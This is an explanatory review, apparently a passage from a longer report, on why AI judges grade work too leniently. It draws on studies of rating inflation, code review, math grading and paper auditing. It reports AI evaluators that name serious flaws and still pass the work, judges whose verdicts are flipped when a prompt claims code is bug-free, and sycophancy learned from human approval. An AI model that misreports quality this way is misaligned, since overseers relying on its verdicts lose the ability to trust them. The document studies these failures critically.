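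Fear of conflict also leads to high ratings and is hard to tell apart from kindness. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, separated the two in a large online labour market, where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%.

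Better work could have caused some of that rise, so Filippas and colleagues looked for measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. For some months, the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave at least four stars. While the platform collected both ratings for the same contracts, the private ratings fell and the public ones rose slightly.

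The written comments also became more positive, but not enough to explain the rise in stars. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the stars from comments written early in the period and applied it to later comments. They estimate that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

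The platform later began to publish averages of the private ratings. Those ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the rise, because each average combined ratings from several employers and a worker could rarely tell who had given a bad one. Reluctance to harm the worker therefore seems to be enough to inflate ratings. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, which makes employers even less willing to give one.

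A model trained on these public reviews would learn from few of the unfavourable opinions, because many employers expressed them only in private. It would also learn to associate harsh words with higher scores than they once received. But Filippas and colleagues did not study language models, so their results show how lenient data can arise, not how it affects a model.

### CEOs, job applications and typing tests

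Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, three rating tasks. The first had no objective standard, the second used work of deliberately varied quality, and the third gave the model performance measurements.

In the first task, the model rated each S&P 500 CEO's performance in 2024. The prompt gave only the CEO's name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. With ordinary labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave about 60% of the CEOs the middle grade and almost never used the lowest. These ratings are not necessarily wrong, since there is no fixed standard for an "unsatisfactory" CEO.

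A second version of the prompt removed this ambiguity by asking the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of S&P 500 CEOs, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. The model gave a 1 to only one CEO (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. Its average grade was about 3.6, whereas the requested distribution would average 3.

The model's lack of information can explain some of this result, because a rater who knows little about a CEO and wants to avoid large errors will choose the middle grade and rarely give a 1 or a 5. But lack of information alone does not explain why the grades leaned upwards.

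Rating several CEOs in one prompt spread the grades out but did not make them stricter. With groups of five and percentile labels, the share of 1s rose to only 0.8%, or four CEOs. The average grade also rose slightly, because the model used the top two grades more often.

For the second task, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write short applications for three entry-level jobs. Each application was assigned one of five equally likely quality levels, from the bottom 20% to the top 20%. A separate instance of the model rated the applications without knowing their intended quality. With ordinary labels and one application per prompt, it mostly gave a 2 or 3 to applications meant to deserve a 1, and a 3 or 4 to those meant to deserve a 2. It rated strong applications more accurately. If the pass mark were 3, many weak applications would pass.

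Group rating reduced leniency in this task, especially with percentile labels. The table shows the average rating of an application of middling quality, which should be 3, and the average distance between the rating and the intended quality, both calculated from the published regressions.

| Labels | Applications per prompt | Rating at middling quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
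| Ordinary | 3 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Percentile | 1 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 3 | 3.6 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 5 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

When the model rated five applications per prompt with percentile labels, it put about 20% of them in each grade. The percentile labels corrected the overall distribution, but the average error of individual ratings was about the same as with ordinary labels and groups of five. They suited this sample because exactly a fifth of the applications were meant to be in each grade. A model that followed the percentages would still put a fifth in each grade if all the applications were good or all were bad.

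The intended quality is also an imperfect standard, because GPT-5-mini may not have made the weakest applications as bad as it was told to. If so, some of the high ratings were deserved.

In the third task, the model rated the typists from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment using the same information the human supervisors had. It was given a worker's result on one page and told that the average worker typed 42.5% of the images correctly, with a standard deviation of 15.5. With ordinary labels, it was much less lenient than in the other tasks but still gave 56.5% of the workers the middle grade. With percentile labels, both the leniency and the bunching disappeared, even though it rated each worker in a separate prompt. Information about the overall distribution seems to have had the same effect here as group rating had on the job applications.

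### What the bonus result shows

Rilke and Sliwka then had the model rate the same workers from 0 to 100, with and without being told that the rating would determine the worker's pay. Being told this had raised human ratings by 9.7 points, but it changed the model's by −0.05 points. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect of half a point.

According to the fitted regressions, a worker who typed three of the ten images on a page correctly got about 35 points from people when no bonus was at stake and 45 when there was one. The model gave 36 in both cases. That score is above 30 because a single page is weak evidence and the average worker got 42.5% right, so the best estimate lies between 30 and 42.5, and 36 isn't lenient. For the same reason, the model gave only about 67 points to a worker who got nine out of ten right. Some bunching towards the middle is therefore the correct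 response to weak evidence and not necessarily a fault in the grader.

Even without a bonus, the model's ratings were about 9 points closer to the workers' true performance than people's. Leniency explains little of this gap, because these human ratings were about right on average. People gave very different ratings to workers with the same result, while the model's ratings followed a single line almost exactly.

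These results give no evidence that the pressure on human raters to be generous affected the model while it was rating. But Rilke and Sliwka tested the bonus only in a task where the model was not lenient to begin with and where the rating was essentially a calculation. They did not mention pay when the model rated CEOs or job applications, where it had more room to be lenient. Adding the sentence about pay to the job application prompt would be a better test and easy to do.

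The result also does not rule out that incentives affect the model indirectly. Supervisors and customers may have written favourable assessments because of incentives, and the model may have learned from those assessments. Rilke and Sliwka call inheritance from human text "a natural explanation" for the leniency towards CEOs, since people tend to avoid very negative judgements in appraisals and in public writing about leaders. They did not test this interpretation, because they used one model and did not vary its training data.

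The results on the three tasks fit this interpretation, because the leniency faded as the prompt gave the model more information. But any learned default would produce that pattern, whether it came from the original text or from later tuning. The labels may also have contributed to the leniency, since "meets expectations" is a natural choice for someone about whom nothing bad is known.

Inheritance also can't fully explain how AI graders behave. All eleven of Sunkavalli's models scored English essays lower than trained human raters did, which copying human leniency alone would not produce. Text about CEOs may be more favourable than text about student essays, so a model could inherit different habits for different subjects. To test that idea, researchers would have to measure the tone of the text about each subject first, then use it to predict which subjects the model grades leniently.

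### Models before and after tuning

One way to investigate where leniency comes from is to compare a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text, with the version its developer tuned to follow instructions and give answers people like. If tuning causes the leniency, the base model should grade more strictly.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,099 research proposals, extracted from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the results removed. The models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The paper compared their verdicts with labels based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models passed 91.8% of the sound proposals and failed only 26.0% of the unsound ones.

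With the standard prompt, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B failed 19.0% of the unsound proposals and passed 92.5% of the sound ones, while the tuned version failed 19.2% and passed 92.8%. These nearly identical results suggest that the leniency was already there before instruction tuning, which fits the inheritance hypothesis, but they do not show that lenient human ratings caused it. The model could also have been unable to recognise the flaws, or have learned from other text that published-looking research is usually sound.

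The base model's leniency also changed when Ho and colleagues told the model to reject proposals unless they were clearly rigorous. It then failed 98.7% of the unsound proposals but passed only 3.4% of the sound ones. The tuned version also became stricter, but by less. An explicit instruction can therefore override an inherited default, at least in this model, but it did not improve the model's ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

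When a tuned model grades differently from its base model, tuning may have taught it to judge rather than changed its standards. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that the base models it tested could not apply a written grading criterion at all. This is less of a concern for Ho and colleagues' result, because their base model evidently could do the task about as well as the tuned one. Tuning could have changed the model's standards only if an opposite change in ability cancelled the effect almost exactly.

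A more serious limitation is that Ho and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and Qwen may be unusual. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base and tuned models from five families on prompts with misleading cues. In every family except Qwen, the base model almost never changed its answer to follow a cue, while the tuned version did so far more often. This is one reason to suspect that tuning for politeness is a cause of lenient verdicts. A base model may also have been trained on text written by earlier tuned models, in which case it would not show what a model learns from human writing alone.

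Two other comparisons cover more models but do not involve grading. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, in a separate prompt, the probability that it would fail. They added the two numbers, subtracted 100 and called a positive result optimism. But a positive result means that the model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions, which is closer to a habit of saying yes than to optimism. That habit could still matter when a judge has to answer whether a piece of work is valid.

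Tuning lowered this measure in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Some of the Llama base models often gave answers in an unreadable format, so their figures are less certain. When the prompt stated the true probability, the bias disappeared in all sixteen tuned models that Cho and Koshiyama tested. Similarly, GPT-5-mini's leniency nearly disappeared once it had objective data.

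In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer opinion surveys when they play a particular person. Most models gave slightly kinder or more socially acceptable answers than real people with the same background. Tuning increased this tendency in four sizes of Qwen2.5 model and reduced it slightly in a fifth size.

Both studies include the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Tuning made its survey answers kinder but reduced its tendency to overstate probabilities. One kind of positivity can evidently increase while the other decreases, so neither is a reliable substitute for measuring how a model grades.

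### Judges trained on skewed scores

Correct training labels can also make a judge lenient if very few of them are failing grades. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, where 89% of the summaries have the top score for consistency with the original article. Those summaries may well deserve their scores, so the skew alone doesn't show that the raters were lenient.

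The high share of top scores, 89%, would still affect a judge trained on these ratings. Suppose the judge notices a possible fault in a summary and must choose between the top score and a lower one. If it was trained to be right as often as possible, it should give the lower score only when what it noticed is at least about eight times (0.89/0.11) as likely in a faulty summary as in a faultless one. If the training data had equal numbers of faulty and faultless summaries, anything more likely in a faulty summary would justify the lower score. The stricter requirement becomes a problem when the judge grades worse work or when false passes do more harm than false fails.

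A judge can learn to overuse the score that is most common in its training data. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) describes a judge that gave a score of 4 far too often. About 56% of its training examples had that score. The developers removed some of those examples to balance the scores, which reduced the judge's average error. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar bias in judges for a recommendation system, which the developers also addressed by rebalancing the data. Process reward models can have the same problem if most of the reasoning steps in their training data are correct.

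These cases are the most direct evidence that a skewed mix of scores can distort a judge. The distortion won't always be towards leniency, because a judge trained mostly on failing work should lean towards failing. Developers also used this data to train judges for a specific purpose, and a general-purpose model like GPT-5-mini may not learn from ordinary text in the same way.

The experiment with example verdicts in the prompt showed that the mix of labels can matter even without training. Only the accepting examples had a large effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* suggests this is because the judge already leaned towards accepting, so the rejecting examples merely cancelled that lean. The paper's results give this explanation little support, because with balanced examples the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate, and below it in three of four cases.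 There was also only one set of mostly accepting examples, and it contained a different mix of question types. The increase in leniency is large and probably real, but the lack of an opposite effect needs more testing.

Balancing the scores only partly solves the problem when people's ratings are too high. Giving failing examples more weight can help a model learn to fail a certain kind of bad work, but only if raters sometimes fail that kind of work. Otherwise, the training data contains no failing examples of it.

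None of these experiments trained the same judge once on lenient human ratings and once on more candid ratings of the same work. The freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied collected the data for this comparison, because employers rated the same contracts in public and in private. If a judge passed more bad work when trained on the public ratings than when trained on the private ones, that would be direct evidence that models learn leniency from human ratings.

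## Errors the judge does not see

Even a judge that doesn't grade generously will pass bad work if it misses the errors. To fail work for a good reason, it has to identify what a correct result would look like, compare the work with that, and find where they differ. Each step can go wrong, and accompanying text, such as a confident explanation or an earlier score, can make that more likely.

### Grading without an answer key

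Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe the first step with a simple model. A judge without a reference answer works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and passes the work only if the two answers match. Correct work passes whenever the judge is right, so

TPR = c.

Wrong work passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If there are k possible answers and the judge is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong ones, then

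TNR = 1 − (1 − c)/(k − 1).

On questions with four options, a judge that answers 70% correctly passes 70% of right answers (its TPR) and fails 90% of wrong ones (its TNR). A judge that guesses has a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 75%, so it passes 25% of answers whether they are right or wrong.

The formulas imply that ignorance alone makes a judge too severe. When answers are free text, k is very large and two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the TNR is close to 100% even for a judge that gets most questions wrong. A low TNR therefore needs another cause. One possibility, which Chen, Wei and colleagues include in their model, is that the judge and the author tend to make the same mistakes. If all the judge's mistakes matched the author's, the TNR in the four-option example would fall from 90% to 70%. It would fall further if the judge did worse than usual on the questions the author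 got wrong. That is likely, because hard questions tend to be hard for both.

The other possibility is that the judge passes anything in which it finds no fault, even if it cannot confirm that the work is correct. If such a judge found a quarter of the faults and rarely reported one that wasn't there, its rates would roughly match those that Jain and colleagues measured on student feedback.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested their model while a program repeatedly revised an AI agent's written instructions. The judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones on research mathematics, where they could solve very few problems themselves. They did better on factual questions and graduate-level science. The judges also decided which revisions to keep. Those with too little competence accepted harmful revisions, while a more competent one erred only by rejecting good ones. The model covers only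 questions with a single right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues also point out that checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem, for example when the answer has the wrong units.

A more direct test is to give the same judge the answer key and see which verdicts change. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) ran this test in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first assessed what the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without one, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels where those were available. The 85% is a maximum and counts changed decisions, so it doesn't measure how often judges normally accept wrong answers.

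*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a better estimate of the effect's size. On 500 test pairs, a judge with neither background knowledge nor a reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. Supplying the relevant knowledge raised it to 85.2%, and supplying the reference answer instead raised it to 91.9%. With the reference answer, the judge failed only 4.4% of the correct answers, which implies that it failed about 88% of the incorrect ones (its TNR). Some of the improvement from the reference answer comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

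The lack of reference answers may also explain why scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this clustering when it tested twelve judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, and suggests that most responses look strong when judged alone. This is consistent with judges passing any response they cannot fault, although many of the responses may have deserved high ratings.

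### Comparing the work with a reference

Judges make fewer false passes when they have a reference answer, but they can still grade incorrectly. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references were too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too harsh on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. References also work poorly for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as summarization.

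A wrong reference can cause false passes. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges on the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. The experiment replaced the correct value in the reference text with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On two of the benchmarks, the judges then accepted wrong values 20 to 58 percentage points more often and correct values 15 to 57 points less often.

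Judges do not always follow the reference so closely. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also replaced correct references with wrong ones, on factual questions, and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training. The results may differ because a model has learned many facts about the world but has not learned the right value for a particular software command. In either case, a wrong reference can lead to a wrong verdict.

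### Code that the prompt calls bug-free

A judge can also give the right verdict without finding the flaw. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured both the verdict and the reason for it. They selected 250 files with known security vulnerabilities from open-source projects, along with the repaired version of each. Three of the vulnerable files were empty placeholders, which left 247 pairs. The median file had about 700 lines, and the typical repair changed five lines.

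Four models judged every file under five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, two suggested that the code had a bug (one weakly, one strongly), and two suggested that it had none (one weakly, one strongly). The strong versions named the type of vulnerability. The models had to answer yes or no and point to a line of code. Whenever a model reported a bug in a vulnerable file, the researchers checked its answer against the actual fix. The table shows the results for the neutral prompt and for the strong claim that the code was bug-free.

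| Model | Vulnerable files failed, neutral | Repaired files failed, neutral | Vulnerable files failed, "bug-free" | Real flaw named, neutral | Real flaw named, "bug-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |

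When the models were told that the code was bug-free, the share of vulnerable files they failed fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. Even the weak suggestion lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's share from 68% to 15%, but it changed Gemini's and DeepSeek's by less than two points.

However, the neutral results show that these models could barely distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. GPT-4o-mini failed 97.2% of the vulnerable files (its TNR), but it also failed 96.8% of the repaired files. Most of its alarms were about something other than the vulnerability that the repair had fixed.

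The effect of the "bug-free" claim differs between models. With the claim in the prompt, the share of vulnerable files that DeepSeek failed fell by 43 percentage points, but the share in which it named the real flaw fell by less than 4 points. Most of the failing verdicts it dropped had therefore been correct without naming the real flaw. GPT-4o-mini named the real flaw in about 77 files without the claim and in 8 with it. There is no way to tell from its answers whether it missed the other 69 or so flaws or noticed them and deferred to the prompt.

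The evidence is weak for Mitropoulos and colleagues' conclusion that framing causes missed vulnerabilities much more readily than false alarms. Telling the models that repaired code had a bug raised false alarms by only 1 to 14 percentage points, but three of the four models already failed more than 92% of the repaired files, so their rates could hardly rise. Testing whether the "bug-free" claim mainly moved the pass threshold would also require comparing how often the models failed repaired files with and without that claim.

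All four models are small or date from 2024, and few users would tell a judge outright that the code has no bugs. But submitted work often includes an explanation of why it is right, which can have a similar effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that accept images as well as text. Attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer reduced rejections by about 13 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones.

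Some of those judges could evidently recognise the errors, but plausible explanations reversed many of their correct verdicts. Of the answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with an empty explanation that gave no support for the answer.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

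Many systems have an AI write something, grade it, revise it and grade it again. If the earlier grade stays in the prompt, it can influence the new one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 texts of middling to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers.

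Eight models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. They requested 192,000 evaluations and received 185,271 usable ones.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the earlier score and attempt number than when it included no history. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. Scores fell by less than 0.1 points for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable change. Code reviews were the least affected of the four kinds of text.

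These results are evidence of anchoring but not of leniency. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the anchor produced more failing verdicts. A high earlier score might well cause false passes, but the experiment did not include one. It is also unclear whether the number itself caused the effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score about as much after seeing an earlier score of 3.9 as after seeing 1.0, but on one summary, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score.

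A second experiment is more relevant to lost failing verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 marketing campaign messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had correctly labelled 219 of them as drifting or prohibited. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of these 219 messages, either "compliant" or the wrong kind of problem. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of them correctly without this hint, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those when shown it. So at most about 10% of its correct verdicts became passes.

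The effect was larger on the 222 messages that the older model had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. A wrong verdict left in the prompt can therefore prevent a second judge from correcting it, whether it was too lenient or too severe.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

A model that has learned the wrong date for a historical event will write that date in an answer and, as a judge, accept it as correct. If developers use the same model to write and grade answers, it is likely to miss its own errors.

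Researchers have often looked for this problem by measuring *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted trusted "gold" judgments of quality from the judge's scores. It found self-preference even in models trained to reason at length. But a judge can also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard and it cannot tell which answer is right.

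In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than another model and measured how likely it was to still vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a third model's similarly poor answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is not favouring its own work.

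Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, and on average the researchers attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions an average vote of 33.5%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more, so it showed no self-preference. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers to open-ended requests an average vote of 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

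The reason matters less for the number of false passes, because Llama 3.1 8B still gave bad answers at least a third of its vote, no matter who had written them. Hiding the author's identity would not help with that.

Telling a judge who produced a piece of work can change the score it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer, which let them hold quality constant. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told whose work they were scoring. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Some self-preference may be harder to remove, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found several leading models that were good at distinguishing good work from bad but still clearly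 favoured their own.

Judges from different companies can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 92 criteria for medical answers on which Jev, a model designed to choose among fixed options, disagreed with the human label. Three general models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. Shared errors would help explain why a majority vote of Jain and colleagues' fourteen judges caught so little of the invalid feedback.

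### How much of a low true negative rate this explains

The largest effect that could apply to ordinary grading comes from the judge not knowing what a correct answer looks like. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge's TPR and TNR added up to 129% without knowledge or a reference and to 184% with the reference. The sum was about 121% for a typical judge in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Missing knowledge could therefore explain most of a judge's inability to separate good work from bad, at least where each question has one right answer. This is less certain for feedback on student programs, where many different comments are valid.

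But a judge that misses errors may pass too much or fail too much. Jain and colleagues' judges passed nearly everything, while three of the four models in the security experiment failed nearly everything under the neutral prompt. Both groups were poor at telling good work from bad, but they differed in what they did when unsure. One guess is that models tend to say yes, whether they are asked if feedback is valid or if code is vulnerable. That does not fit Jin and Chen's judges, which often answered no when asked whether correct code met its requirement.

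AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project page for Jain and colleagues' work, calls the low true negative rate (TNR) an "agreeableness bias". The rates alone do not support that explanation over a simpler one, such as that the judge detects errors poorly and passes answers by default.

The other effects probably explain less. Self-preference in the narrow sense cannot be the main cause of Jain and colleagues' result, because the experts labelled feedback from only six of the fourteen models, so the TNRs of the other eight judges do not involve their own work. If plausible explanations lowered a TNR by 13 points, it would fall from 90% to 77%, which is serious but far from 25%. Anchoring requires an earlier score or label, which a judge grading a piece of work once does not normally see.

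Stronger models miss fewer errors on questions they can solve. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers. Claude Opus was right about 95% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku about 70%. GPT-5.6 scored about 84% without reasoning and 93% with it. Most of the smaller decision models reached 90% to 93% when given the reference answer, which largely made up for their lower ability. Because the test is pairwise, these figures do not translate directly into a true negative rate (TNR).

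More capable judges are not clearly better at resisting misleading context. Of the judges Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 changed their scores more than any of the small models did, and within the Llama family the effect did not shrink steadily as model size increased.

Stronger authors also make errors that are harder to find. If a developer upgrades the author and the judge together, the easy errors disappear and the harder ones remain. The judge's TNR could then stay the same or fall even though the judge has improved, just as Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower TNR on Sun and colleagues' hard runs than on their full sample.

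## Flaws the judge reports and then excuses

A judge can find a serious flaw, describe it accurately and still pass the work. Let d be the share of bad work in which the judge reports a flaw serious enough to fail it, and e the share of those reports that it then excuses. If the judge never fails bad work for any other reason,

TNR = d × (1 − e).

A judge could have a TNR of 25% because it reports only a quarter of the serious flaws and excuses none of those, or because it reports all of them and excuses three quarters. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the judge's written assessments.

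### Assessments that are harsher than the score

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described this behaviour in a post about getting Claude to build complete applications without human help. The system had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and a generator wrote the program one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below the threshold, the work went back to the generator.

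The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs, the engineer saw the evaluator find real problems, argue that they were not a big deal and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs, so both faults led it to pass work that should have failed. Its grades began to look reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt. If the thresholds already applied in the early runs, the evaluator must have excused the problems by raising its grades. This is one team's observation of one system, with no count of how often the problem occurred, and the engineer judged the evaluator's grades only against their own opinion.

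In the three examples of mathematics grading below, from Mao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro each time mentioned a weakness for which the human expert had deducted marks, then excused it by deducting far less or nothing.

| Weakness the judge mentioned | How it treated the weakness | Judge's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "major error" in simplifying a trigonometric function | Gave credit for later steps that built on the error | 11/14 | 2/14 |
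| No general proof about a sequence, and a wrong sum | Deducted one point for the proof and three for the sum | 10/14 | 5/14 |
| Missing algebra in a geometry answer | Assumed the student had done it | 14/14 | 9/14 |

With a pass mark of half the points, the first two students would have passed instead of failed. The excuses have some basis, since many teachers give credit for sound work that follows an early mistake. In the first example, though, the expert judged that the error invalidated the later proof. Mao and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate generous scoring, so the cases do not show how common it is.

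In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor for research packages, which contain a paper's claims, experiments and code along with a record of what the researchers tried. They planted five errors in each of 23 packages. One of the five was a claim recommending an approach that the record listed as a dead end. The auditor reported this contradiction in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22.

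The auditor also had to score the relevant category from 1 to 5 using a written rubric, which called for a 1 if the record contradicted the claims and a 2 if the documentation was merely boilerplate. In all 22 cases, the auditor gave a 3 or a 4. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall average up to the acceptance threshold.

For this error, d was about 96%, and e was 100% if only a 1 or a 2 counts as failing. The auditor reported only 5 of 23 cases of another planted error, an experiment meant to test a claim that did not exist. The same grader can therefore fail to give a failing verdict either because it misses the flaw or because it reports the flaw and excuses it, depending on the flaw. When it scored the dead ends, the auditor may have been averaging one bad claim with the sound material around it, but that does not follow the written descriptions.

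*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI reviewers of research papers often raised integrity concerns and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

### Contradictions in both directions

Jin and Chen looked for contradictions between the verdicts and explanations of their five code judges. They gave each verdict and its explanation to GPT-4o, with instructions to ignore whether the code was correct and decide only whether the explanation supported the verdict. GPT-4o labelled each pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, and recorded the direction of any contradiction.

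| Judge | Contradictions | Passed the code but described a fault | Failed the code but described it as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 7% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% | 27% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 158 | 72% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's contradictions were more evenly split. Each model gave nearly 3,000 verdicts with the two prompts that asked for explanations, so contradictions made up about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 5% of Gemini's and Mistral's. GPT-4o also checked its own explanations, so its lower count is harder to interpret.

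When a judge describes a fault but still passes the code, the fault may be imaginary and the pass correct. Llama had about 72 of these contradictory passes. Its published error rates imply that it passed faulty code only about 47 times with these prompts, so at least a third of its contradictory passes were correct verdicts with wrong explanations. Gemini had about 130 contradictory passes and passed faulty code a similar number of times, but the two groups could overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

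A judge can reach the correct verdict and still misdescribe the flaw. When the judges correctly failed faulty code, they identified the right type of fault in their explanations only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They were much better at describing the symptom, such as a wrong output.

The order of the output also limits the comparison with Anthropic's evaluator. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so a judge that contradicted itself had passed the code before it described the fault. Their longest prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no", so a judge that passed the code had little opportunity to contradict itself in this way.

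### How training on human approval could reward leniency

One proposed cause is that developers train models to give answers people like. Suppose a user shares an essay and a model drafts two replies. Both mention that the main argument fails, but one also calls the essay strong. A human rater prefers the kinder reply. The developer collects many such choices, trains a reward model to predict them, and trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters choose kind replies more often than their quality justifies, the language model is rewarded for kindness itself.

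There is early evidence that human choices contain such a bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *PARROT* (2025), the 2023 study analysed about 15,000 comparisons between replies and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made a reply about 6% more likely to be chosen. The study also found biased feedback in several major assistants.

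Training can magnify a small preference. If a kind reply beats an equally good blunt one 56% of the time, a standard reward model gives it about 0.24 more reward, the natural logarithm of 56/44. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result of training multiplies the original odds of a kind reply over a blunt one by

exp(0.24/β),

where β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that raters would not need a strong bias to produce a strong habit.

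The model would then have to carry this habit into judging, where the author may never see the reply, and this step is the least certain. Politeness also does not easily explain why the text and score don't match. A model that had learned to please authors should soften its words, but Gemini wrote "major error" and softened only the score. Politeness could still be the cause if raters object more to a low grade than to a frank comment. The reverse combination also occurs. After the changes to its prompt, Anthropic's evaluator called a music program "a strong app with excellent design fidelity" and then listed core features that were missing.

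### Inflated praise in recent models

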